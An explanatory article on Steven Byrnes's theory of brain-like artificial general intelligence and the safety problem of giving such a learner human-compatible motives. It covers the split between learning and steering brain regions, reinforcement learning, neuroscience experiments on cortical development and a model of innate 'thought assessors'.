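# Brain-like artificial general intelligence and how it could be steered toward safe behaviour

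## What is brain-like AGI?

Brain-like artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical computer system that would learn and plan by principles similar to those of the human brain, and so could do the range of intellectual work that people do. Such a machine would learn about the world by itself, but its programmers would have to supply the signal that makes it pursue some outcomes and avoid others. Nobody knows which signal would reliably produce a machine that cares about people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written much of the detailed literature on this safety problem. His account mixes established neuroscience with his own conjectures, and most of it appeared on internet forums without peer review.

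### Definitions

Researchers have no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Byrnes uses the term for an algorithm that can work out what is going on and get things done, including by using language, science and technology, roughly as adult humans and groups of humans can. By "general" he means the sort of ability that got people to the Moon, not an ability to solve every problem. People had no evolved instinct for going there, like the one birds have for building nests, so they invented what they lacked. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes, as a test case, founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. In January 2026, Byrnes judged that existing language models fell far short of that.

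Alignment is a narrower idea than safety. The short definitions accompanying *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, describe a safe AGI as one that does nothing bad and an aligned AGI as one that does what we want. A machine with hostile aims may be safe while it stays locked in a box, and a well-meaning one may be unsafe because it causes an accident out of ignorance. Byrnes writes mainly about motivation, meaning whether the machine is trying to do what its makers intended.

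*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the preprint version of Byrnes's series, describes a brain-like algorithm as one that uses "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". Byrnes counts an algorithm as brain-like whether engineers find those principles by studying brains or reinvent them without studying neuroscience.

Whole brain emulation would scan one person's brain and simulate its neurons and connections. The copy would presumably start with that person's memories and character, whereas a brain-like AGI would start with a learning procedure and almost no knowledge. Neuromorphic chips are hardware whose components imitate neurons, for instance by communicating in brief spikes. Byrnes expects ordinary chips to be able to run a brain-like AGI, and a neuromorphic chip could also run software that has no goals and does no planning. Large language models, the systems behind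 today's chatbots, first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and developers then train them further with rewards. Adam Marblestone, who has researched both brains and machine learning, writes in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that no current AI learns fully continuously, as an animal does.

A brain-like AGI also need not have human-like motives, because a programmer who copied the brain's way of learning could pair it with any drive. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the examples of a drive to increase a company's bank balance and a drive to invent a better solar cell, neither of which any animal has. Byrnes expects such alien motives by default, unless someone works out how human motives operate and persuades developers to build them in.

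### The parts of the brain involved

The neocortex is a wrinkled sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick that wraps around the brain and would cover a large dinner napkin if flattened. It handles much of perception, language and reasoning. The striatum, beneath it and deep in the forebrain, helps select actions and learn from reward. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and reproduction. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, wakefulness and many reflexes. Some of these reflexes are intricate. Safe swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit to time dozens of muscles in the head while keeping track of breathing, according to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not passed peer review.

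Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. He calls the regions that do so the Learning Subsystem. They include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he estimates that they make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. He calls the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, because one of its several jobs is to send training signals to the learning parts. He holds that the genome specifies most of the Steering Subsystem's circuitry directly, as a long list of particular rules. One rule produces goosebumps when the animal is cold, and another makes it feel hungry when it is short of food and starts rewarding the cortex for finding some. On this view, squirrels and humans have roughly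 similar learning machinery, and squirrels end up burying nuts and humans pursuing social status largely because different signals train them.

This division of the brain is a proposal that neuroscientists have not adopted as standard anatomy. Its supporters draw the border in slightly different places. Chen and Macosko, who base their case for the division on recent atlases of brain cell types, put the pallidum on the steering side. The pallidum sits next to the striatum in the basal ganglia, most of which Byrnes counts as learning machinery. Evolutionary psychologists tend to reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch.

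### Reinforcement learning, with a mouse

The proposal's terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour using a score. For example, a hungry mouse leaves its nest, runs along a hedge and comes to a bramble bush with ripe berries.

The reward function is the rule that scores the mouse's present situation. Eating while hungry scores well, say 10 points; eating on a full stomach scores little; a thorn in the paw scores below zero. Running along the hedge scores nothing, and this creates a difficulty, because the mouse has to run along the hedge to get the berries. It needs some estimate of how much reward lies ahead, and that learned estimate is the value function. A common way to learn it is to correct each guess by means of the next one:

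V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the mouse's current place, r is the reward it gets on leaving that place or finishing there, and s′ is the next place it reaches. The learning rate α sets how large each correction is, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose α is one half, γ is 1, and every value starts at zero. On the first outing the mouse eats the berries, and the value of the bramble rises from 0 to 5. On the second, the mouse passes from the hedge to the bramble, which is already worth 5, so the value of the hedge rises to 2.5. Eating the berries then raises the value of the bramble to 7.5. On the third outing, the value of the nest exit rises to 1.25. Value thus spreads backwards from the food to the places that lead to it.

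The term in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the mouse expected and what it got. Marblestone notes in his essay that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely parallels this error, which is one reason neuroscientists took up reinforcement learning.

The critic is the part of the system that holds the value function. The actor chooses what to do and trains on the critic's errors. If turning left at the nest leads to something better than the critic had estimated, the actor becomes more likely to turn left. A mouse with only these two parts would act from habit, so if a fallen tree blocked the hedge, it would have to find a new route by trial and error.

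A world model removes much of that need. It is a learned ability to predict the consequences of events, including actions the mouse has not taken. The mouse can consider the ditch, predict that it comes out near the bramble, let the critic score that prediction, and set off. Planning means generating possible courses of action, predicting where they lead, and choosing among them by estimated value. Reinforcement learning that uses a world model in this way is called model-based.

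The mouse plans using its value function, and the reward function only confirms or corrects the estimate afterwards. If birds stripped the bramble overnight, the mouse still sets out for it and corrects its estimate on arrival. Similarly, programmers write a machine's reward function, but the machine learns its own value function, which may or may not match what the programmers meant. Yet everything the machine comes to pursue depends on the reward. Chen and Macosko give the example of the chess program AlphaZero, which learns all its strategy from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes gives the opposite case of MuZero, a related program that also learns its own world model, which will produce random outputs forever if its reward is set to zero at every step.

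Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, writes that brain-like AGI would differ from every known algorithm, but that the features that matter for safety would have much in common with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, with the addition of a value function with many dimensions. He thinks the critic in the brain predicts overall reward and also many separate reactions, such as tears or goosebumps. He classifies brain-like AGI by what trains it. In his view, whether a network learns from rewards or from labelled answers, and how those signals are computed, matters a good deal for safety, while the choice of network matters much less. He concedes that the label covers a very large and varied family of designs, and he does not promise that his conclusions apply to all of them.

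### From Hawkins to Byrnes

Byrnes credits his interest in the subject to Jeff Hawkins, a technologist turned neuroscientist who set out his ideas in *On Intelligence* (2004) and returned to them in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). Hawkins divides the brain into an "old brain" and a "new brain", the neocortex, which he calls the organ of intelligence. He also builds on neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's idea that the whole neocortex runs on one repeated principle, whether a given patch handles sight or language. If so, much of the brain's complexity lies in old parts that an engineer could ignore.

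A second line of thought gave the innate parts a larger role. In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity that a system adjusts itself to reduce, such as its error rate. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that the brain also optimises cost functions, which differ between regions and change as the animal develops. They proposed that this optimisation takes place within an architecture already suited to the problems of behaviour. An area that recognises faces might first train on a crude built-in cue, two dots above a line, before moving to subtler signals connected with social reward. A duckling stores a template of its parent, then uses it to set targets for learning other skills.

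Byrnes's series combines the two ideas by describing a general-purpose learner, as in Hawkins, directed by many evolved signals, as in the 2016 paper. He completed the fifteen posts, which together are as long as a 300-page book, in May 2022 and substantially revised them in January 2026. He dropped Hawkins's distinction between old and new because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both subsystems. Chen and Macosko likewise separate the subsystems by what each computes, regardless of its evolutionary age.

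### Copying the procedure without understanding the result

In *Book review*, his discussion of *A Thousand Brains*, Byrnes describes the argument that the brain is too complex to imitate. It has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, its cortex has 180 distinct areas by one count, and some 50,000 new neuroscience papers still appear each year. Many experts conclude that understanding the brain well enough to build AGI is centuries away.

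Byrnes argues that an engineer could build a brain-like AGI without understanding an adult brain. He compares knowing how to build one to knowing how to train a convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition program. A student can write the network's architecture and learning rule in a few pages of code, run it on a million photographs and get a program that tells dogs from cats. The student may still have no idea what any of the millions of numbers in the finished network does. Understanding the brain in full would be like also explaining every one of those numbers, along with the physics of the chip. Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, had already made a version of this point with the circuits of Adrian Thompson, who in the 1990s used artificial evolution to configure a chip and got a working device that was very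 hard to explain.

The comparison is sound, but it leaves open how long the brain's recipe is. If the cortex is a fairly uniform learner, the recipe could be short. Marblestone and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They see no grounds for assuming that a generic learning algorithm, however powerful, would learn what humans need to know in the order they need it, and they suppose that evolution supplies a carefully timed sequence of cost functions to ensure that this happens. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), who also look to the brain for a route to AGI, argue in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* that the task is to find built-in assumptions that make learning fast without making it narrow. Byrnes accepts that some innate help, such as curiosity or a pull towards human speech, may be indispensable early in training, but he thinks the list is short enough to find.

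If he is right, engineers could use the shortcut to build the machine while its learned knowledge and motives remained as opaque to them as the numbers in the student's network. Building it would not require them to solve the safety problem first.

Estimates of when this might happen are little more than informed guesses. In an interview around 2020, Hawkins thought the necessary understanding of the brain was less than twenty years away. Byrnes wrote in 2022 that the project might well be finished "within the next decade or two", and in 2026 gave a range of 5 to 25 years for a superintelligent version, adding that it could come sooner or later. Others doubt that the brain is the relevant model. The software firm Galois's *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an undated blog post, raises the possibility that AGI will come from networks that look very little like a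 brain. Byrnes expects developers to converge on the brain's general type of design because he thinks language models will not reach general intelligence, and Marblestone sees substantial overlap between this view and the plans of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Many in the field think instead that large enough language models will get there without continual learning or an explicit world model. If they are right, Marblestone writes, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

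## Does the cortex learn from scratch, and where do its goals come from?

Engineers can hope for a short recipe for brain-like AGI only if the genome contains one and most of what an adult cortex holds comes from experience. Byrnes claims that both are true. He holds that the genome supplies the cortex's learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning speed, but not its content. The cortex has billions or trillions of adjustable quantities, which most researchers assume to be the strengths of synapses. According to *Two subsystems*, these start at random values. Byrnes traces innate drives to the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, goals that someone could put into words, such as getting out of debt, develop later from those drives and what the cortex has learned.

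The cortex could learn from scratch even if its structure varied from one area to another. A programmer can join several networks of different designs, start them all with random weights, and still have a system that learns from scratch. A uniform cortex would not prove that it learns from scratch either, because evolution could have stored knowledge in the fine connections of tissue that looks alike under a microscope. Uniformity mainly affects how long the instructions for building a cortex need to be.

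### Is the cortex general-purpose tissue?

The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to Mountcastle's work in the 1970s. Byrnes summarises Hawkins's version of it in an early post, *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*. Hawkins pictures the human neocortex as about 150,000 columns, each with a surface of roughly one square millimetre and the same kinds of neurons in the same layout. As evidence, he cites microscope studies of different areas and the fact that people blind from birth use their visual cortex for other things. Byrnes was impressed but found the proposal slightly at odds with the variety of human instincts, such as those for physics, living things and language. He has since placed the innate part of most instincts outside the cortex.

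In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Marblestone and Thomas Dean disputed the idea that the cortex is uniform. They argued that neuroscientists had not shown that any single circuit repeats across the cortex, and that it more plausibly contains a variety of elementary computations, which different areas combine in different ways. If they are right, an engineer would have to work out many designs instead of one. Marblestone now writes in Asterisk that the neocortex is "relatively simple and consistent" in structure, though he still attributes part of its ability to existing architecture. The 2014 argument is a serious objection to the idea of a short recipe for the cortex, but a weaker one to learning from scratch, since each of the varied parts could still start without content.

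Experiments on ferrets tested more directly whether an area's inputs determine what it does. Signals from the eye normally reach the visual cortex through one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex through another. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) described an operation on newborn animals that caused some nerve fibres from the retina to grow into the auditory thalamus. The auditory cortex then developed while receiving signals from the eye.

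A neuron in the normal visual cortex responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons with similar preferences form patches that meet at points, like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for this arrangement in four rewired ferrets and compared them with three normal ones. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, and they also formed pinwheels. The map was less orderly, with larger, less regular patches and 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. The long-range connections within the tissue had also changed, and in several respects were intermediate between those of auditory and visual cortex.

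Sur's group also tested behaviour, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the animals to go left when a light appeared to the intact side and right when they heard a sound, then showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, which suggests that they took the signal for a light rather than a sound.

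These results are strong evidence against the idea that the genome equips auditory cortex for hearing alone, but they do not show that the tissue is interchangeable. The poorer map suggests that the auditory cortex kept some organisation of its own. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports that rewiring altered the connections between the two hemispheres but left the projections from thalamus to cortex unchanged. The researchers also operated at birth, so the experiments tested how cortex develops and provide little evidence about what an adult cortex could relearn.

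### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Face recognition is a good candidate for innate knowledge in the cortex. Faces matter greatly to monkeys and people, and both have small regions, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other objects and are in much the same place in each individual. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) asked whether these patches develop without experience of faces. They wore welders' masks while hand-rearing three macaques from birth, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The macaques had toys, daily play and moving, fur-covered surrogates, and could hear and smell other monkeys, so they lacked the sight of faces but not stimulation in general.

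The researchers then scanned the animals' brains while showing them pictures. Normally reared monkeys had four or five face patches. The deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent responses to faces, or none that passed the statistical threshold. After the team excluded tissue that preferred objects, the pattern of face responses still correlated strongly between scans in normal monkeys (0.72), but not in deprived monkeys (0.02). Yet the deprived monkeys had regions for bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their response to hands, which they had seen every day, covered an average of 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normal group.

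The experiment involved only three deprived animals, and it cannot show on its own whether the patches never formed or formed and then faded. Work on normal development favours the first reading. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues scanned macaques from the age of one month to two years and found that face patches emerged over the first year (*Development of the macaque face-patch system*, 2017). Other categories also point to experience, as some are too recent for evolution to have prepared regions for them. The review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reports that young monkeys trained on human symbols develop regions for those symbols, and that people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have regions that respond to its characters.

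### What the cortex has before experience

These regions appear in the same places in different individuals, which experience does not explain. Arcaro and Livingstone attribute this consistency to maps that exist at birth. In newborn macaques, the entire visual system is already organised into maps in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Molecular gradients lay out the cortical areas and set the axes of the maps, and spontaneous waves of activity in the retina refine the maps before birth. The broad layout is present even in people blind from birth.

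The maps also have a shape bias. Cortex that handles the centre of the visual field favours small, curved features, while cortex that handles the periphery favours large, straight ones. Monkeys and people look directly at faces, which are round, so the cortex that handles the centre is well suited to learning them. On this account, innate biases and viewing habits together determine where face patches form, and the genome need not encode what a face looks like.

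A stronger nativist would argue that the biases go further. Arcaro and Livingstone acknowledge that some neurons respond selectively to faces in macaques only five and a half weeks old, but suggest that these neurons may be responding to simple face-like shapes. They also note that congenitally blind people have category-specific regions in the temporal lobe, including some for faces. But blind people still touch faces and hear voices, so their brains do not show what would happen with no experience of people.

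The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued more generally in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that clever learning algorithms explain less of it than machine-learning researchers think. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is ready to hunt when it hatches, before either could have learned much.

Part of Zador's argument is that the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. Identifying one of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of each of its 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times too few. Zador concluded that the genome must encode compact wiring rules, and that evolution favours rules that make an animal competent at birth or able to learn very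 quickly.

Byrnes can accept much of this, because he also thinks animals have a large amount of innate behaviour. The examples of colts and spiders do not show that the relevant wiring is in the cortex (spiders do not have one), and he would put a newborn mammal's reflexes mainly in the brainstem. The disagreement is over how far compact rules also prepare the cortex for its later work. The inherited maps are a clear example of such preparation, so "random" is too strong a word for the state of the cortex at birth. But the maps organise incoming signals without identifying what the signals depict, so they leave the claim about learned content largely intact, at least for vision. The deprivation experiments do not settle whether the content of language or intuitive physics is also learned.

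### Why innate drives need senses of their own

If the cortex has to discover its own categories, evolution cannot easily tie innate reactions to them. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field often means that a bird is diving at it. The mouse should run the first time, because it may not survive to learn from the outcome. Byrnes argues that the visual cortex cannot trigger this escape. It may or may not learn to represent expanding dark shapes, and even if it does, the neurons involved will differ from one mouse to another, so the genome cannot specify a connection from them to the escape circuit.

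In Byrnes's account, the brain solves this with a second visual system that does not depend on learning. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain (the upper part of the brainstem), receives visual signals and can detect a few simple patterns. One innate circuit detects the looming shape and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Byrnes finds the same duplication in other senses. Taste signals go to both the cortex and a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In fruit flies, smell signals reach both the mushroom body, a centre for learning, and the lateral horn.

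In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats the double sensory processing as clumsy evolutionary design. Byrnes thinks an engineer would choose it deliberately, because a learned system can pick up the smell of one particular tree, which no gene could anticipate, while a hardwired system works on the first day. His explanation is persuasive for the looming shape. But the two pathways are weaker evidence that the cortex learns from scratch, since evolution could also have kept an old, fast visual system alongside a cortex with plenty of innate knowledge.

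The innate system can also direct what the cortex learns about. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem turns a newborn's attention towards faces, citing a 1991 proposal by John Morton and Mark Johnson, and he believes something similar happens with speech. He suggests that a brain-like AGI driven by curiosity alone might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people altogether.

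Researchers disagree about whether the preference for faces is innate. Arcaro and colleagues tracked where their monkeys looked and found that normal animals preferred faces even before they had face patches, whereas the face-deprived animals did not. They concluded that looking at faces is not innate. But *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, describes Japanese macaques that had seen no faces for several months and still preferred them to other things, and reports similar evidence from three-week-old rhesus macaques. These findings could both be right if infants have a crude early preference that fades or shifts when they never see a face. A crude preference would be enough for Byrnes's theory, which requires only a rough cue to supply the cortex with examples. If even that preference turned out to be learned, he would lose his best-known case of innate guidance, but he would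 still have the example of the looming shape.

### Counting cell types

A subsystem made of many special-purpose circuits should need many types of cells. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of where those types are found. The team sampled 92 locations in the brains of 55 mice and measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei. Cells with similar activity fell into 4,998 clusters, nearly all of them neurons. The team then mapped many of the clusters onto thin slices of a mouse brain and counted how many types were needed to account for 95 per cent of the mapped points in each structure. The midbrain had the most types by this measure, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the two lower parts of the brainstem.

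Marblestone takes this as support for Byrnes. He reasons that a learning system needs a fairly generic scaffold and a rule for filling it in, while a built-in teacher has to contain a lot of specific information about how its species lives. The ranking fits that picture, and the researchers who produced it were cataloguing cells, not testing Byrnes's theory.

A count of cell types gives a slight variation the same weight as a large difference. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) used similar methods to sort about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. They found that the upper part of the brain has fewer types of neuron, but these differ sharply from one another, while the lower part has more types that are closely related. The brainstem also has to run breathing, swallowing and other bodily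 functions, and its variety of cells could serve those jobs without sending any training signals to the cortex.

Studies of individual circuits give better evidence about goals. Marblestone points to recent work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another set of hypothalamic neurons that combines the animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These findings support the claim that the hypothalamus contains innate social drives. The theory still has to explain how such a drive comes to respond to something the cortex has learned, such as a colleague's good opinion.

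### Is this the triune brain again?

This picture may remind some readers of the "triune brain", a discredited theory that Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s and 1970s and Carl Sagan helped to popularise. It describes the brain as three layers that evolved in turn: a reptilian core for basic functions, then a limbic system associated with emotion, then a neocortex for reason. This account of evolution is wrong because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of every layer, including the tissue that in our lineage became the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. Byrnes dropped Hawkins's labels "old" and "new" for the same reason. The theory also groups together structures that differ in function and in how they develop in the embryo.

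Byrnes admits the resemblance but rejects the evolutionary history, arguing that the learner and the circuits that steer it have grown more elaborate together since the first vertebrates. He suspects the pairing is older still, because the fruit fly's mushroom body seems to share an origin with the cortex. Marblestone adds that the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, as one would expect if an ancient learning system received many different training signals. According to Byrnes, the biggest change in intelligent animals was scale. The telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain by volume, 51 per cent of a chicken's and 87 per cent of a human's.

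The two-part picture therefore avoids the evolutionary criticism, but it is more vulnerable to the complaint about grouping. Byrnes groups the cortex, cerebellum and amygdala together although they differ greatly in structure, and Marblestone concedes that the steering regions can still rewire to some extent throughout life. The grouping is defensible if it classifies regions only by whether their useful output comes mainly from learning, which experiments can test region by region. It would be misleading if readers took it to mean that each group works as a single unit.

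### What the safety argument depends on

Byrnes's warning about AGI could hold even if much of this neuroscience is wrong. It does not matter for safety whether the pallidum counts as learning or steering, whether one circuit repeats across the cortex, or whether a newborn's attention to faces is innate. If the cortex starts with inherited maps and some knowledge of physics, a brain-like AGI would need a more complicated design and might take longer to build, but those innate features would not determine its goals.

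The argument depends on general ability being separable from human motives. If the wiring that lets people reason also made them care about one another, engineers who copied that wiring would also reproduce some of that care. Byrnes's main counterexample is the high-functioning sociopath, who can understand the world and other people while apparently lacking some of the usual social drives. The example is suggestive, but Byrnes bases it partly on knowing a couple of such people, and a person who lacks some social drives still has many other human ones.

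Existing machines show the separation more clearly, though only in narrow tasks. The same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the reward and data its programmers supply. If an engineer starts a learner with random numbers and gives it a reward, it learns from scratch, whether or not the cortex does. Evidence about the brain bears on whether such a system could reach general intelligence, and on how much of the human brain's design its builders would have to copy to make it kind.

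## How can fixed instincts steer a learner whose concepts they cannot read?

A person can lose sleep over a debt, or feel pleased because a colleague praised her work. The genome cannot wire the concept of debt or praise to a circuit for dread or pleasure, for the same reason that it cannot wire a mouse's visual cortex to its escape circuit. An innate detector like the mouse's would not help either, because a debt has no typical shape, sound or smell. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes gives debt, popularity and soy sauce as examples of things that the hypothalamus and brainstem have no information about, unless someone can explain how that information gets there.

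A programmer would face the same difficulty with a brain-like AGI. To reward it for caring about human welfare, she would need to know which of its learned numbers represent human welfare. Unlike evolution, she could stop the machine and look inside, but Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he points out that the machine's model of the world might have millions of unlabelled entries and would keep changing as the machine learned. While she stopped to inspect her machine, a less careful competitor could let its own run at full speed.

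### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more definitions, so the reader never learns what any word means. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, since its symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to categories that the system learns to recognise through its senses. A system that has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way can work out what a zebra is from a description.

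The cortex largely meets Harnad's condition, because it builds its concepts from what the animal sees, hears and touches. The innate circuits are the problem, because they receive activity from a vast number of cortical neurons and have no way to interpret it. Like Harnad's solution, Byrnes's starts from a few signals with a fixed connection to the world, such as a sweet taste, and lets learning attach other things to them. But in Byrnes's account the innate circuits receive only a forecast, for instance that a stress hormone is about to rise, and never acquire the concept of debt.

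### Learning when to flinch

The basic component of Byrnes's model is a circuit that predicts a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. *The short-term predictor*, the fourth post in his series, gives the example of someone on a golf course who often hears a shout of "Fore!" and gets hit in the face half a second later. The person soon starts to flinch at the shout.

Byrnes describes this circuit using three kinds of signal. The supervisor is the signal to be predicted, which here indicates a blow. The context is a large collection of signals from elsewhere in the brain, most of them irrelevant. The output is the prediction, which triggers the flinch. In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens its connections from context neurons that tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor. Neurons that represent golf gain influence because they often fire before a blow, while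 the influence of neurons that represent the colour green stays small because they fire just as often when no blow follows.

The genome therefore has to specify only where the supervisor comes from and what the output does, not which neurons represent golf. The circuit finds the useful neurons by their timing, and these can differ from person to person.

A simple equation captures how the prediction grows:

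p ← p + α(s − p)

Here p is the prediction, s is the signal that arrives, and α is again the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.2, p starts at 0, and a blow (s = 1) follows every shout. The prediction rises to 0.20 after the first pairing, then to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67 after the next four. If the blows then stop, s is 0 and the prediction drops to 0.54 after one harmless shout. Psychologists have described animal conditioning with rules of this form since the 1970s. Byrnes describes his predictors mostly in words, and real ones would be more complicated.

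This is supervised learning, in which the correction shows what the output should have been. A reward shows only how well things went, so the learner must find a better response by trial and error. Byrnes therefore expects that evolution used supervised learning wherever a suitable supervisor existed. One exists for flinching, but a mathematician whose proof has failed receives no signal showing which step she should have taken.

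A reader commenting on the post asked why the genome could not set some of the connections in advance, so that the circuit worked passably from birth and then improved. Byrnes replied that he doubted any part of the human brain works like this, but that it would make little difference to his argument, because learning would still supply nearly all the information in the adult network and the genome still could not depend on a particular neuron keeping a particular meaning. His reply is reasonable for debt, but less convincing for ancient concerns such as faces or snakes, where a partly prewired predictor could do much of the predicting.

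### From a thought to a decision

Byrnes uses the term "thought assessor" for a predictor that forecasts a Steering Subsystem signal from the cortex's current thoughts. He supposes that the brain has hundreds of them, perhaps thousands. Separate assessors predict salivation, tears, goosebumps and the release of the stress hormone cortisol. A much larger one predicts whether things are going well or badly overall. It acts as the critic in reinforcement learning, and LeCun's proposed design for AI also includes a trainable critic.

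Suppose a woman once fell behind with her rent, went hungry for a week and had a landlord shouting at her door. The hunger and shouting set off innate stress reactions, and her assessors learned to predict those reactions whenever she thought about owing money. Years later she sees a sofa in a shop window, and her cortex produces the thought of buying it on credit. The thought activates the neurons that represent debt, so the cortisol assessor predicts a high level of cortisol, while other assessors predict comfort.

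These predictions form what Byrnes calls a scorecard. Its entries are the same whatever a person is thinking about, and each goes to a fixed destination in the Steering Subsystem, so innate circuits can respond to the scorecard without any information about sofas or loans. They combine it with what they detect directly, such as pain, hunger and temperature, to produce a single good-or-bad signal, which Byrnes calls valence. If the valence is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another, perhaps of saving up first. If the valence of the new thought is positive, that thought persists, calls up further thoughts and begins to direct the muscles. Later events correct the assessors. If she borrows the money and no hardship follows, the predicted stress does not occur, and the cortisol assessor predicts less cortisol next time.

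Byrnes thinks that people and animals compare plans partly by considering them one after another, because the thought of going to a café and the thought of going to a gym use many of the same neurons and cannot both be active at once. *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point* (Johnson and Redish, 2007) provides direct evidence of this in rats, from recordings of neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular place. When a rat paused at a fork in a maze, the neurons for places ahead of it fired, first along one arm and then along the other. The recordings show that the rat's brain represents options in turn, but not that innate circuits grade each one.

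The model also explains why most people cannot cry at will the way they can move a thumb, but some can cry by imagining something sad, such as kittens shivering in the rain (Byrnes's example). On his account, tears come from the Steering Subsystem, and the cortex can bring them on only by producing a thought that the relevant assessor has learned to associate with crying.

Byrnes holds that the Steering Subsystem gives force to considered goals as well as urges, so he does not see the two as a contest between reason in the cortex and instinct in the brainstem. In his view, a hunger striker's wish for freedom draws its force from the same source as his wish to eat, even if the striker regards only the wish to eat as an instinct. Byrnes also considers this subsystem the ultimate source of friendship and the desire for justice. Besides the hypothalamic circuits for company and mating, he points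 to similar ones for parenting and aggression in rodents. He also appeals to David Hume's principle that statements about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be. A cortex that only predicted its senses would learn what is the case, he argues, but would have no reason to want anything. That argument is open to dispute, partly because philosophers disagree about the principle and partly because the principle concerns which conclusions follow logically from which premises, while the question here is what causes a person to want something.

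### Predictions that reach further ahead

A flinch needs only a moment's warning, but someone who feels cold may have to climb the stairs and search a drawer before a sweater makes her warm. Ordinary value learning handles such delays with the temporal-difference error, the bracketed term in the earlier example of the mouse and the berries:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

This error includes the learner's own next estimate, so learning can occur before any reward arrives, as when the hedge gained value from the bramble. The assessor's error, s − p, compares a prediction with a signal that has already arrived. V is also a single estimate of all the good and bad to come, whereas p predicts one particular signal, which may be neither good nor bad in itself, such as the release of digestive enzymes.

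In Byrnes's model, the assessor can learn to predict further ahead because its output feeds back into its own training. Most of the time, no independent evidence about what is coming is available to the innate circuits, so they return the assessor's prediction as the supervising signal. If the person's thoughts change in the meantime, the newer prediction corrects the older one, much as in temporal-difference learning. When something definite happens, such as the person putting on a sweater, the innate circuits override the prediction with their own value. The idea of fetching the sweater stays in the person's mind while they climb the stairs, so the assessor can connect the warmth directly to that idea, without working back one stair at a time.

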